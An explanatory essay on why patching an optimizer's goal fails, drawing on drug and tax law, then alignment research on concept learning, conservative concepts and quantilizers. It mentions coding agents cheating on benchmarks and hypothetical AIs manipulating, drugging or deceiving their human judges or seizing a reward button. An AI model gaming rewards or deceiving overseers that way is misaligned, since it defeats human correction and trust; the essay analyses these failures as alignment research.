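The European Union Drugs Agency (EUDA), which keeps a wider count, was monitoring 1,050 new psychoactive substances at the end of 2025, according to its *European Drug Report 2026* (2026). European countries reported 50 of them for the first time that year, or about one a week. Only around 400 of the older ones appeared on the market in 2024, so the total is closer to a record of what producers have tried than a list of what is on sale.

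The count alone doesn't show that bans cause new drugs to appear, since a producer might also introduce a drug because it is cheaper or stronger. The evidence is better for the chemicals used to make drugs. Governments ban many of these ingredients, and producers respond with what EUDA calls "designer precursors". These closely resemble the banned ingredients, usually have no known legitimate use, and are made to get around the controls. The finished drug is often the same as before, so the ban is the most obvious reason for changing the ingredient.

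HHC, a cannabis-like drug, is a less certain case. It appeared in Europe in 2022, when sellers marketed it as a legal alternative to cannabis, and it came under international control in December 2025. EUDA describes the similar drugs now on sale as replacements for HHC, but European countries had identified 40 drugs of this type by the end of December, so most of them can't have been reactions to an international ban that was only weeks old. Sellers may have expected that ban or reacted to earlier national ones. UNODC (2025), the United Nations drugs office, reports that China, for example, banned HHC in July 2025.

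### Bans on whole families

A legislature can instead ban a whole chemical family, including members that nobody has made yet. China did this for fentanyl-related substances in 2019 and for synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate cannabis, in 2021.

Broader bans seem to have slowed the arrival of new drugs. EUDA credits legal controls in Europe and in the producing countries with part of the fall in the number of new substances each year, particularly in the families they targeted. But the quantity on the market has not fallen. European authorities recorded 55 tonnes of new psychoactive substances in 2024, up from 41 tonnes in 2023, and five substances made up almost 90% of the 2024 total. Fewer new drugs can mean that sellers have settled on a few successful ones.

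Synthetic cannabinoids had already gone through several generations before China's ban. Britain banned what officials called the "third generation" in December 2016, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). After China banned the whole family, supplies to Europe fell and the two dominant compounds became much harder to find. Producers then seem to have moved manufacture instead of changing the drug. EUDA now sees signs that the same drugs are being made in Europe, where police have dismantled laboratories. In 2024 the Dutch authorities seized more than 107 kilograms of one of the two compounds.

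Drugs like HHC, which producers make by modifying compounds found in cannabis, also spread after 2021. They accounted for 16 of the 27 new cannabinoids that European countries reported in 2025. The other 11 were fully synthetic, so new drugs of that older type were still appearing.

In recent years, legislators banned one family of synthetic opioids, banned individual drugs from another by name, and then banned that whole family as well.

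| Control in China | Opioids in Europe |
|---|---|
| 2019: all fentanyl-related substances | Nitazenes largely replace drugs derived from fentanyl |
| July 2024: 46 substances, including some nitazenes | Orphines, a further family, appear during 2024 |
| July 2025: all nitazenes | Reports of orphines increase |

The table shows only the order of events. For the last row, EUDA considers the increase in orphines "likely linked" to China's ban on nitazenes. Orphines had reached Europe the year before the ban, so it can explain at most why they became more common. EUDA's *Rapid drug market shifts create new risks and challenge Europe’s preparedness* had suggested that China's earlier control of ten individual nitazenes might push the market towards other families.

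There is more direct evidence that the 2024 list was too narrow. According to China Daily, Chinese narcotics official Shan Yehua told reporters that the government decided to ban all nitazenes after it found people abusing new substitutes despite the existing controls. Officials have an interest in presenting their bans as necessary, but they were at least describing specific compounds that had been found and were not on the list.

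The evidence is weakest for the claim that China's 2019 ban on fentanyl-related substances caused the rise of nitazenes. The claim is plausible because pharmaceutical researchers had already developed nitazenes in the 1950s, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's summary *Nitazenes*. Producers may have turned to them only when fentanyl derivatives became riskier to make. However, UNODC reports that Europe has had more distinct nitazenes than fentanyl derivatives every year since 2021, while North America still reports many different fentanyl derivatives. The ban applied to producers supplying both continents, so it can't fully explain the change in Europe.

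Fentanyl also remains dominant in the United States. According to the DEA's information sheet *Nitazenes* (2025), the agency's laboratories had analysed 1,048 samples containing a nitazene since January 2020, compared with about 60,000 samples of fentanyl powder or tablets over the same period. Most American traffickers evidently kept selling a drug that was already illegal to traffic rather than look for a legal substitute, much as an optimizer incurs a penalty that is smaller than its gain.

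### Broad standards

The US Federal Analogue Act of 1986 is meant to cover substitutes in advance. If a substance is "substantially similar" in structure and effect to a drug in the two most restricted categories, and someone intends it for human consumption, the law treats it as if it were in the most restricted category. A court can apply this test to a drug that nobody had heard of in 1986.

It is hard to decide how similar a drug must be to count as "substantially similar". In 1992, a federal court in Colorado found the definition too vague to apply to one drug, after experts had disagreed about whether it met the test. The Act hasn't made lists unnecessary, because once a drug is listed, prosecutors no longer have to prove in each case that it resembles another one. Many nitazenes are on the American list of the most restricted drugs, and the DEA took a further temporary measure in August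 2025.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the supply, for human consumption, of anything capable of producing a psychoactive effect, apart from a list of exemptions. One of its stated aims was to end the "cat and mouse" game in which slightly altered drugs appeared after each ban. Unlike the American Act, it doesn't also require a similar chemical structure, so altering a drug's chemistry doesn't help a seller unless it also removes the effect that buyers want.

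The Home Office review found that open sale had largely ended. Police identified 332 shops that had stopped selling these drugs, and the large majority of British online sellers had withdrawn them or closed before the Act took effect. Use among adults fell considerably, mainly among people aged 16 to 24. Defendants argued that the Act did not cover nitrous oxide or synthetic cannabinoids, but the courts ruled each time that it did. In the two and a half years before the review, the government did not need to change the list of exemptions.

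But new substances kept appearing in Britain, though the review bases this finding on a small number of samples. It suggests that producers still gain by evading the 1971 Act, which has heavier penalties, and that they may be designing drugs to evade other countries' laws. Neither explanation involves a loophole in the 2016 Act. Sellers who stayed in the market mostly broke the law. Street dealers seem to have become the main source of these drugs, and use in prisons continued or increased.

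The Act applied to the whole country at once, leaving no region for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much of the change it caused. The review gives some reasons to credit the Act with much of the fall in use. Overall drug use did not fall in the same way, and people did not appear to become less willing to admit taking these drugs. Even so, the government later returned to narrower bans. UNODC reports that in January 2025 the government added a definition of the whole nitazene family to the 1971 Act, although the 2016 Act already prohibited supplying new psychoactive drugs in general.

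### Judging the purpose of a tax scheme

Tax authorities have a similar problem with people who follow the wording of the law but not its purpose. Suppose an investor loses £1,000 in a scheme but can claim a loss of £100,000 under the wording of a tax law. The legislature can close that loophole, but advisers can then look for another way to create a large loss on paper.

Britain's general anti-abuse rule, which came into force in 2013, is meant to cover both schemes. Pinsent Masons' *The UK's General Anti-Abuse Rule* says that the tax authority, HMRC, can use it against arrangements that are within the letter of the law but not what Parliament intended, and can adjust the tax bill to cancel the advantage. HMRC's *Information about the general anti-abuse rule* lists signs of abuse, including an intention to exploit shortcomings in the law and a tax loss much greater than the economic loss.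 In the example, the gap between £1,000 and £100,000 would be a sign of abuse whichever loophole produced it.

Two tests limit the rule. According to *Dirty dozen*, an article from the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, it must first be reasonable to conclude that a tax advantage was a main purpose of the arrangement. The arrangement must also fail a "double reasonableness" test, which means it is abusive only if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable course of action. It can pass this test even if HMRC, or most people, would consider it unreasonable. A panel of independent tax specialists gives an opinion on each case before HMRC can apply the rule.

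Because of these safeguards, the rule doesn't apply to many lesser schemes. *Bill Dodwell comments on the GAAR guidance* describes it as broadly drafted but aimed only at "egregious" schemes. Even with the safeguards, Phillips and Stewart (2013), in *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance*, found that it was still "not clear cut" what counted as abusive when an arrangement was unlike the examples in HMRC's guidance. As in drug control, the broad standard supplements the specific rules, and HMRC says in *Tax avoidance* that it will keep using its older methods too. It is hard to measure how much avoidance the rule has prevented, because a scheme that an adviser decides not to sell leaves no record.

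### What a standard costs

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains why legal systems keep both rules and standards. He defines a *rule* as a law whose content is set before people act, and a *standard* as one that leaves some of its content for a court to decide afterwards. "Do not drive faster than 50 kilometres an hour" is a rule, and "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" is a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats a law's level of detail as a separate matter. A ban on a chemical family is much broader than a ban on one drug, but both are rules.

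Rules typically cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard costs 10 to write and 5 per case to apply. For a drug that appears in only ten cases, the rule costs 110 and the standard 60. For a drug that appears in a thousand cases, the rule costs 1,100 and the standard 5,010. So it makes sense to cover rare new drugs with a standard and list the drugs that become common, which is roughly what the United States and Britain do.

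An optimizer may compare millions of plans, so having people apply a standard to each one would take an enormous amount of work. The designers could have the AI apply the standard instead, but an instruction such as "do nothing that violates the purpose of these rules" works only if the AI understands the purpose, and the designers wrote patches because they couldn't specify that purpose.

Standards also depend on trust in the interpreter. People accept a court's ruling on an unforeseen case partly because judges have to give reasons and higher courts can overrule them. When a concept has open texture, a judge may have to extend it to cases that earlier usage didn't settle, and so decide what the law will be. People also can't always tell beforehand what a standard forbids, so some will avoid harmless things to be safe and others will take a risk. Kaplow notes that conduct is more likely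 to follow a rule than a standard when people can easily work out what the rule requires.

### How far the analogy goes

The legal record supports Arbital's mechanism in cases where people's incentive to find alternatives stays the same. Demand for drugs continued after each ban, so producers had a reason to look for drugs the latest ban didn't cover. When legislators banned larger families of drugs, producers switched to other families, moved production, or broke the law, so the replacement was not always the most similar drug.

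In other respects the analogy makes patching look safer than it would be for a powerful AI, because people who evade a law still share most human values. A tax adviser who finds a loophole wants money but usually doesn't want to hurt anyone, and would reject most harmful schemes even if no law banned them. Drug producers are a worse case, since some sell opioids that kill their customers. But even they have no reason to alter everyone's brains, unlike the AI in Arbital's story, which chooses actions using only its measure of happiness and a list of penalties.

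People also have to consider what a court might do to them later. Most of the British online sellers gave up before the police could act, and they would not have done so without courts and prisons to enforce the penalty. An AI that nobody can shut down or edit has no comparable reason to worry about how a judge will interpret its instructions.

A single loophole seldom destroys a legal system's ability to respond. A new opioid can kill people before anyone bans it, but legislatures can still ban it afterward. EUDA counts 18 deaths with confirmed exposure to opioids called orphines between June 2024 and January 2026, and legislatures can still ban orphines. An AI with a faulty definition of "person" might do far more harm before anyone noticed, or might prevent its designers from correcting the definition.

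The analogy is too pessimistic in one respect. National legislators can't change what drug users want and have little power over producers abroad, but an AI's designers decide how to train it and what options to give it. If they can change its goal, they don't have to leave the original incentive in place and keep banning the behavior it produces.

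## Can a system learn the intended concept instead of following a list of exceptions?

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong proposes that designers who can change an AI's goal might use patches to teach it what they meant. Each patch serves as an example, and the AI has to work out what the examples have in common. After separate rules against breaking white, blue and red vases, it should conclude that it must not break any vase.

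Armstrong hopes that an AI given patches against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying people who are drunk might infer that it must not imprison small children. But these four patches have no obvious feature in common. They fit both "do nothing that a sensible owner would object to" and "do nothing that the owner will discover and complain about". Armstrong asks whether enough varied examples would let an AI deduce most of the other restrictions people want without simply learning to manipulate the human.

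Unlike a written penalty, a learned penalty can extend to similar options. In the first vase example, the route through the white vase scored −10, the route through the blue vase −11 and the careful route −20. Suppose the robot learns a penalty of 100 for breaking the white vase, judges the blue one to be 90% similar, and applies 90% of the penalty to it. The blue route then scores −101, and the robot takes the careful route. But suppose the robot could also clear its path in 12 seconds by shutting a child in a cupboard, which it judges to be 5% similar to breaking a vase. That option scores −17, so the robot chooses it over the careful route. To rule this out, the robot has to learn why the owner objected to the broken vase.

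One of Armstrong's readers gave some reasons to expect neural networks to generalize well from patches. Networks that memorize individual examples tend to be more complex than networks that find a general pattern, and complex solutions are harder for the usual training methods to reach. For example, "don't break white vases" is more complex than "don't break vases" because it also requires a test for colour. The reader added that an AI that is unsure of its reward function should treat actions similar to very bad ones as risky.

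### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

A commenter on the post pointed out that this argument works only if the unwanted rule is the more complex one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits its experience may be that reward comes from the button. Armstrong himself later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post.

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes a similar difficulty in teaching an AI the concept of a strawberry. One person holds up objects to the AI's camera, and another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. "Strawberries" and "events that make this person press the button" fit the examples equally well. An AI that learned the second concept might study the person's psychology and find another way to get the button pressed. Showing it more strawberries wouldn't help, because the person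 presses the button for those too. Arbital suggests restricting the AI to concepts that relate the object to the button without passing through the person, but lists this as an open problem.

A commenter on the same article describes a mild case from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Researchers showed a robot how to put a block into a slot, trained it to recognize success, and then trained it to achieve what it recognized as success. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, though it was far away. The commenter believed that the researchers solved the problem by also giving the robot its joint positions. This patch probably worked because the joint positions gave direct information about the block's location, but nobody has a comparable sensor for welfare.

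### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong's later work is about what an AI should do when features that used to occur together no longer do. He calls this change *model splintering* and the task of extending a concept across it *concept extrapolation*. On AXRP, he gave the example of an AI trained on pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". At first the AI doesn't need to distinguish the expression from the word. If it then learns to change the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling face. Armstrong wants it to notice that its reward could now mean either the expression or the word, and to generate both interpretations as candidates.

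Even a very simple picture has a huge number of candidate features. In another of Armstrong's examples, every picture shows either two zeros or two 1s, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but an AI could also use each curve of a zero to tell the pictures apart. Unlabelled pictures can help by showing which features vary separately. If the AI sees many pictures of a zero above a 1, it has a reason to ask whether the top or bottom digit matters, but no reason to ask about the individual curves.

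In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on a simple platform video game. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places.

Their own agent, ACE, explored 50 of the new levels without reward. It compared what it saw with its earlier experience and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. In one version, a person looked at a picture representing each goal and chose one of the goals. A "prudent" version maximized the average of the two goals.

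| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% |

The standard agent did slightly better than the baseline, probably because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It ran past coins and kept jumping against the right-hand wall. In the same situation, ACE went back for the coin, which is good evidence that its goal had changed. The percentages are harder to interpret because ACE practised on the new levels for 100,000 steps after the human choice and the standard agent did not, so some of ACE's advantage may come from practice. ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels, perhaps through poor play rather than a wrong goal. The algorithm is proprietary, so the result is difficult for other researchers to check.

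According to Fortune (2023), Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many examples, and his company aimed to build an agent that needed none. Needing fewer examples matters for a concept like "person". ACE could learn which goal was intended only after it had seen coins in unusual places. Exploring a video game to find them harms nobody, but an AI that learned about unusual persons in the same way might have to create some. ACE's supervisor also had an easy choice, since anyone can see whether a picture shows the character reaching a coin.

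Despite these difficulties, Armstrong is hopeful about concepts like happiness. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, the hypothesis that best fits its rewards is always that it should produce more such videos. He strongly believes, but has not proved, that the next-best hypothesis would be close to "make actual humans happy", because human happiness explains the videos far better than, say, the movements of Jupiter's moons do. If so, designers could rule out the hypothesis about producing videos and be left with roughly the right concept.

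He also points to successful extrapolations in history, such as the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although he acknowledges that others have failed. He thinks human rights have been fairly easy to extend because humans are clearly distinct from other animals. A large surviving population of Neanderthals would have made this harder. One of his suggestions is that a society could decide not to create such borderline cases, but an optimizer that benefits from persons that take few resources to make has a reason to create borderline cases.

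If several extrapolations seem reasonable, an AI might combine them. Armstrong mentions adding their logarithms, so that each extra unit of a value counts for less. Suppose the AI can divide ten units between liberty and freedom from pain. An equal division scores ln 5 + ln 5 ≈ 3.2, while nine units of one and one of the other score ln 9 + ln 1 ≈ 2.2. The AI therefore avoids sacrificing either value completely. The method doesn't work when two extrapolations are exact opposites, and Armstrong describes it as a placeholder.

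### What language models have changed

In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. The wish doesn't specify that she should arrive alive and unhurt, so it could come true if something threw her out of the building. A language model asked to help would not normally make this mistake. Language models can also explain why a patient in a coma is still a person, or why a life spent on heroin is usually a bad one. It is therefore no longer plausible that such concepts are impossible to convey to a machine.

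Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this progress should make people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) more optimistic, and directed his argument at Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. His subject was *value identification*, which requires a function that people can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understood human values might not provide one, because it might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gave generally reasonable answers to ethical questions, so Barnett thought it was probably on the way to providing such a function, about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment. He did not accuse the three of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values.

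Soares holds that directing a powerful AI at any chosen goal is much harder than choosing the goal. In remarks that Barnett quotes, he recalls people arguing that an AI could of course learn about human values by reading Wikipedia and observing humans, and that the hard part was making it care. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to reach GPT-4's level of language ability so early, and said this had changed some of their views about AI.

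Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that his essay makes a narrower point, about how much information human values contain. The amount matters because designers have to get all of that information into the AI's goals, even if the AI already understands it. He added that nobody can connect a judge of outcomes directly to an AI's goal, because the judge has to exist physically. If the judge is a person pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button also works. Barnett answered that judging is usually easier than producing, and that people can use other tools to evaluate and monitor an AI without losing control of the process.

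Barnett seems right that one part of the problem has become easier. Arbital called the complexity of value a central difficulty of value identification, and Soares said in a 2017 talk that the story of the flooding cauldron was a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett doesn't expect AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron, and the behavior of today's language models supports his view. But Yudkowsky's objection is about an AI that tries to get a high score from the judge, and good answers to ordinary questions are little evidence of what would happen then. People can now convey "person" and "welfare" well enough for many everyday uses, but this doesn't settle whether the conveyed concepts are safe to maximize.

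In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Joe Carlsmith agrees that an AI could know what honesty means without being motivated by it, but he thinks the concept is more likely to shape the AI's motives if the AI learns it early. Natural selection could not give our ancestors a desire for genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. Language models learn what "honesty" and "harmlessness" mean from human writing, before most of the training that shapes their conduct. Carlsmith also criticizes pessimists who count an AI's strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count its good behaviour as evidence that it is easy.

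Coding agents can understand a goal without pursuing it. The models that cheated on SWE-Bench Pro tasks could presumably have explained the difference between fixing a program and copying the answer.

### Do good verdicts survive a search?

Carlsmith compares language models with image classifiers. Small changes that wouldn't fool a person can make a classifier mislabel a picture. Yet classifiers don't have to match human judgment in every case to be reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike those in their training. This is reassuring for someone sorting holiday photographs, which weren't chosen for getting a high score from the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for high-scoring images, they found abstract patterns that the network labelled with great confidence.

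For an optimizer, the largest error matters more than the average one. Suppose a judge rates plans from 0 to 100 and is never wrong by more than 5 points. The highest-rated plan is then at most 10 points worse than the best plan, because the best plan is rated at most 5 points too low, the highest-rated plan is rated at least as high as the best plan, and its true value is at most 5 points below its rating. This holds however many plans the optimizer considers.

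Now suppose the judge is wrong by only 1 point on average but rates one plan at 100 when its true value is 10. The judge does better than before in most tests, but an optimizer that finds this plan will choose it. Tests on ordinary cases mainly measure average error, so they can make the more dangerous judge look better.

Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on reward models suggest that such errors are common. People could usually see what was wrong with the chatbot answers in those attacks, but an error about a scrambled mind or a program that might feel joy would be much harder to spot.

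An optimizer could also exploit inconsistent verdicts, even if none is clearly wrong. Suppose a language model classifies a paused digital mind as a sleeping person under one description and as a stored file under another. An AI rewarded for the number of living persons would use the first description, and an AI forbidden to destroy persons would use the second. Training the model to give the same answer for both descriptions would close this loophole, but that answer could still be wrong. People's intuitions about populations also conflict, so a model that learned them faithfully would learn the conflicts too.

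In the discussion under Arbital's article on open problems, one commenter wanted to treat almost all these difficulties as learning problems and thought that experiments would show which were hard. The reply was that the two sides might not be able to test their disagreement before it mattered. A system may seem to have learned a concept perfectly because its test cases are just like its training cases, but such a test leaves out the most important part.

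A learned concept can become one more patch. Suppose developers teach an AI to avoid lying, but it also pursues a long-term goal that lying would advance. Carlsmith describes the concern that the AI will find a way to get the same result without quite lying, which makes the exact boundary of the concept matter. By the same argument, even an AI whose concept of lying closely matched human ideals might take power by honest means. Carlsmith thinks the concern is greatest when an AI has very many routes to power, since a ban on lying would then remove only some of them.

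### Conservative concepts

Designers might instead accept that the AI won't learn the exact concept, and train it to stay close to the examples. A *conservative concept* is a simple one that covers the known positive examples and as little else as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the idea with an unstated category of numbers that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28.

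| Possible rule | Numbers it includes |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule, but it includes −1 and 9⁹⁹⁹, which are quite unlike the examples. The last rule is the narrowest, but it isn't simple and can never include anything new. The two rules in between are simple and conservative. Arbital describes the primes as slightly more complicated and even more conservative. One reader doubted that so few examples could justify using the definition of a prime.

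Designers have to decide how much complexity they will accept for a narrower rule. Suppose they give the three finite rules complexity scores of 2, 5 and 12, add a penalty *p* for each number a rule includes, and have the learner pick the rule with the lowest total. The totals are 2 + 9*p*, 5 + 7*p* and 12 + 4*p*. If *p* is 1, the totals are 11, 12 and 16, and the learner picks the finite set of odd numbers. If *p* is 2, they are 20, 19 and 20, and it picks the primes. If *p* is 3, they are 29, 26 and 24, and it picks the bare list. Any positive *p* rules out "all odd numbers", because that rule includes infinitely many numbers. The examples don't determine *p*, so the designers have to choose how cautious the learner should be.

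A conservative concept of a smiling face might include only smiles on living humans who feel pleasure. It would exclude the molecule-sized smiley faces from Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard, even if nobody had thought to show the AI one labeled as wrong.

### The burrito problem

Arbital's main test case is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The designers show it five burritos and five other things. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates the two groups, nothing in the examples requires that rule to exclude poisoned burritos. The designers could add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it as bad, but the AI might then use ricin. If they add an example with ricin, it might use radioactive iodine, so they would still be patching one case at a time.

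A conservative learner needs much less foresight from its designers. None of the five good burritos contains botulinum, ricin or radioactive iodine, so a narrow rule has a chance of excluding all three, along with poisons the designers have never heard of. The rule must apply to the burrito itself, not its picture, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. It must also be broad enough to allow a sixth burrito that differs slightly from the first five.

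The same caution can apply to how the AI makes the burrito. A *conservative plan* resembles plans that people have already approved, or the ways such things usually happen. The AI would buy ingredients from a shop and cook them rather than build microscopic machines to assemble a burrito. Requiring conservative plans could also catch failures elsewhere in the design. Suppose the designers also limit the AI's side effects, but a loophole in the limit lets it turn everything within reach into pink-painted cars. That plan would probably involve taking stars apart for materials, which is unlike anything people have approved.

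Forgetting something makes a list of exclusions too permissive, but it makes a conservative concept too narrow. The AI may use a poison that designers leave off the list, whereas if they leave a good kind of burrito out of the examples, the AI just doesn't make it.

### What a narrow concept leaves out

Failing to make an unusual burrito is harmless, but other omissions can be harmful. In 1790, a planner that used only familiar treatments would not have proposed vaccinating people against smallpox. An AI that promoted welfare conservatively might ignore a new medicine, or a new way of living that people would have come to love. A commenter on Arbital thought that a conservative AI would be at a significant disadvantage compared with an unrestricted one.

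A narrow concept of "person" can be dangerous. Suppose an AI learns the concept conservatively from examples of living humans, and its rule is "harm no person". A conscious program is unlike any of the examples, so the rule doesn't protect it. Similarly, if a learner's only examples had been the people "all men are created equal" was originally meant to cover, its concept would have excluded women.

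Designers could avoid this by narrowing what the AI may do instead of whom the rule protects. The AI would then learn a narrow concept of "a program that is safe to delete", which is close to the purpose of a nonperson predicate. It would treat everything outside that concept as a possible person. A goal of benefiting persons would still need its own narrow concept of "person".

### Searching inside the boundary

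A conservative concept still includes things nobody has checked. "Primes from 3 to 19" includes 7, 11 and 17, although the person in the example never said whether they belonged. An optimizer with a preference among the permitted options might choose one of these numbers, and the person might have rejected it.

Suppose an AI measures ten properties of each burrito, such as its weight, its cooking temperature and the age of its fillings, and accepts a new burrito only if every property is within the range of the five examples. If told to make burritos as cheaply as possible, it will combine the smallest permitted weight with the lowest temperature and the oldest fillings. One example may have had old beans and another may have been lightly cooked, but perhaps no example combined the two. Ten properties have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of extremes, and five examples can illustrate at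 most five of them. Edge instantiation can therefore happen inside a narrow boundary too, although the results will usually be less strange than a molecular smiley face.

A conservative planner's plans may still be terrible. In Arbital's example, a conservative planner that wants to produce smiles gives people existing drugs such as heroin instead of inventing new ones. Heroin is a familiar cause of pleasure, so a learner that only stays close to familiar causes has no reason to avoid it. Arbital says only that such an AI would be significantly closer to the intended goal than one that made molecular smiley faces.

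Arbital also considers a stricter definition of conservatism. An option would count as exceptional if it were the only permitted one with some special property the optimizer was looking for, such as being the cheapest. But this test might reject everything, because being planned by the AI already makes an event special in at least one way.

Christiano (2016) suggested that the AI should make the thing that is most *likely* to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Suppose it assigns 60% probability to the theory that any fresh food in a tortilla is a burrito, and 40% to the theory that the filling must also be of a familiar kind. A tortilla full of fresh but unknown leaves has a 60% chance of being a burrito, and an ordinary burrito has a 100% chance, so the AI makes the ordinary one without being told to be conservative.

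Yudkowsky replied that this works only if the AI considers the right theories. If the bad examples were stale burritos and the good ones fresh, the AI might keep increasing freshness until the result was no longer recognizable as food, unless one of its theories allowed that a burrito could be too fresh. If it modelled how people classify burritos, it might also produce a weird object that made people suddenly certain, on seeing it, that it was a burrito. He accepted that considering enough theories might amount to conservatism in practice, but thought a direct approach could be easier to engineer.

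### Two senses of learning "burrito"

Three days later, Christiano (2016) distinguished two hopes designers might have. The first is that the AI will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended. In the second, they define a burrito as whatever some actual process, such as a group of people with good tools, would identify as one given enough time, and hope only that the AI predicts this process without mistakes. Christiano felt "hopeless" about the first and was much more optimistic about the second.

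When a judging process defines the concept, an AI that has learned which things are definitely burritos can earn a high reward by making them. Christiano therefore saw little need for designers to work on conservative concepts separately. They would still have to build a judge good enough to define the concept, which Yudkowsky thought was the harder task because an ideal judge would have to recognize every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also doubted that anyone could build a judging machine that the AI could neither take over nor deceive with a poison unknown to its builders.

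Christiano thought the judge probably needs to be only somewhat more capable than the AI it judges. If the judge examines a random 1% of burritos and puts 50 times as much effort into each as the AI put into making it, judging increases the total effort by only 50%. The judge can also examine each step of a plan before the AI takes it, look at the AI's computations, and change the AI's training to make those computations easier to understand. Even so, the AI might think of a deception that never occurs to a more capable judge. Christiano called this the biggest open problem for his approach.

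The distinction is especially important for "person". A judging process can always return a verdict, even on a paused mind that nobody will restart. That verdict may be mistaken if the concept of a person already settles the case. If the concept doesn't settle it, the process has made a decision, and people who wanted a discovery may not notice. An AI that predicts the process perfectly will act on the verdict either way.

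### Referring unfamiliar cases to people

A cautious AI can ask about cases it finds unfamiliar. Arbital suggests that the AI could flag unusual steps in a plan, such as building microscopic machines, and wait for the user's approval. The user wouldn't have to foresee those steps, and the AI could still use a new method if the user agreed.

A system could also ask its users what they mean when its examples are ambiguous. In another case from Arbital, all the photographs of camouflaged tanks were taken on sunny days and all the photographs of empty forests on cloudy ones. An AI that detected that both "tank" and "sunny day" fit the examples could ask for a photograph of a tank under clouds, or ask which concept its users meant. ACE did something similar in the video game, and a single answer raised its success rate from about 65% to 72%.

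Asking a person works best when the AI recognizes that it needs to ask and the person knows the answer. In the burrito example, the AI has no reason to ask about a burrito whose ten measurements are all within the familiar ranges. Flagging unusual combinations of measurements as well would catch more bad cases, but people asked about thousands of steps may start to approve them without much thought. The AI's description of a case can also influence the answer, as when it describes a paused mind as a sleeping person or as a stored file.

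People who don't know whether a program is a person can still refuse permission to run it. They lose little by refusing if the AI can do its job another way, such as by using a simpler model of Fred. Refusing doesn't help once the program is running, because stopping it might kill a person and letting it continue might prolong that person's suffering.

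## Does the problem remain if the system does not maximize the concept?

Patches fail against an optimizer because it searches for whatever they miss, so designers could try building a system that doesn't search like that. Paul Christiano took this view in the comments under Arbital's article on the problem. He didn't expect anyone to build a system that maximizes one thing and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because such a design looked "totally doomed". He argued that if people want to promote something they can't define, they need a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition.

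Christiano therefore read the heroin story as an argument against one kind of design. He suggested that AI researchers who dismiss such stories may agree with him, because they don't expect sophisticated systems to pursue explicitly represented goals. He also thought reasonable developers would mostly explore designs that could work, or that fail for subtle reasons, rather than try to repair an obviously hopeless one.

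Yudkowsky had trouble finding a claim on which he and Christiano clearly disagreed. His best attempt was to ask whether advanced AI systems will choose actions for their consequences or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would. He expected Christiano to say no and to offer *approval agents*, systems that take whichever action their overseer would approve of, as a counterexample. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

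To win this argument, Christiano would need a design that does useful work without searching hard for a high score at any stage, including when it predicts what the overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky would need to show that useful systems do search this way and that what they search for depends on a badly defined concept. He would need the second point because some searches of this kind are harmless. For example, a program that looks for the shortest proof of a theorem optimizes over a rich space, but does no harm because another program can check the proof exactly.

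A speaker in the dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* supports Yudkowsky's side by arguing that choosing actions for their consequences is a fairly simple and effective way to achieve goals, so anything that achieves goals efficiently tends to approximate it. If someone ranked every possible plan for curing cancer by its chance of working, most of the promising ones would involve this kind of reasoning and acquiring resources. The argument is more convincing for curing cancer than for booking a flight, which a system can do by copying what people usually do.

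The search may also happen during training. A chatbot doesn't obviously compare millions of answers before it gives one, but its developers may have trained it by rewarding high-scoring answers, which is a form of optimization. Coding agents learned to copy solutions this way. So a system that maximizes nothing when it acts can still behave in ways that a maximizing process selected.

### Choosing at random from the better options

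Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, a system that stops short of maximizing. It starts with a distribution of actions that its designers trust, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks these actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the best fraction *q*. If *q* is 0.01, it picks from the best 1%.

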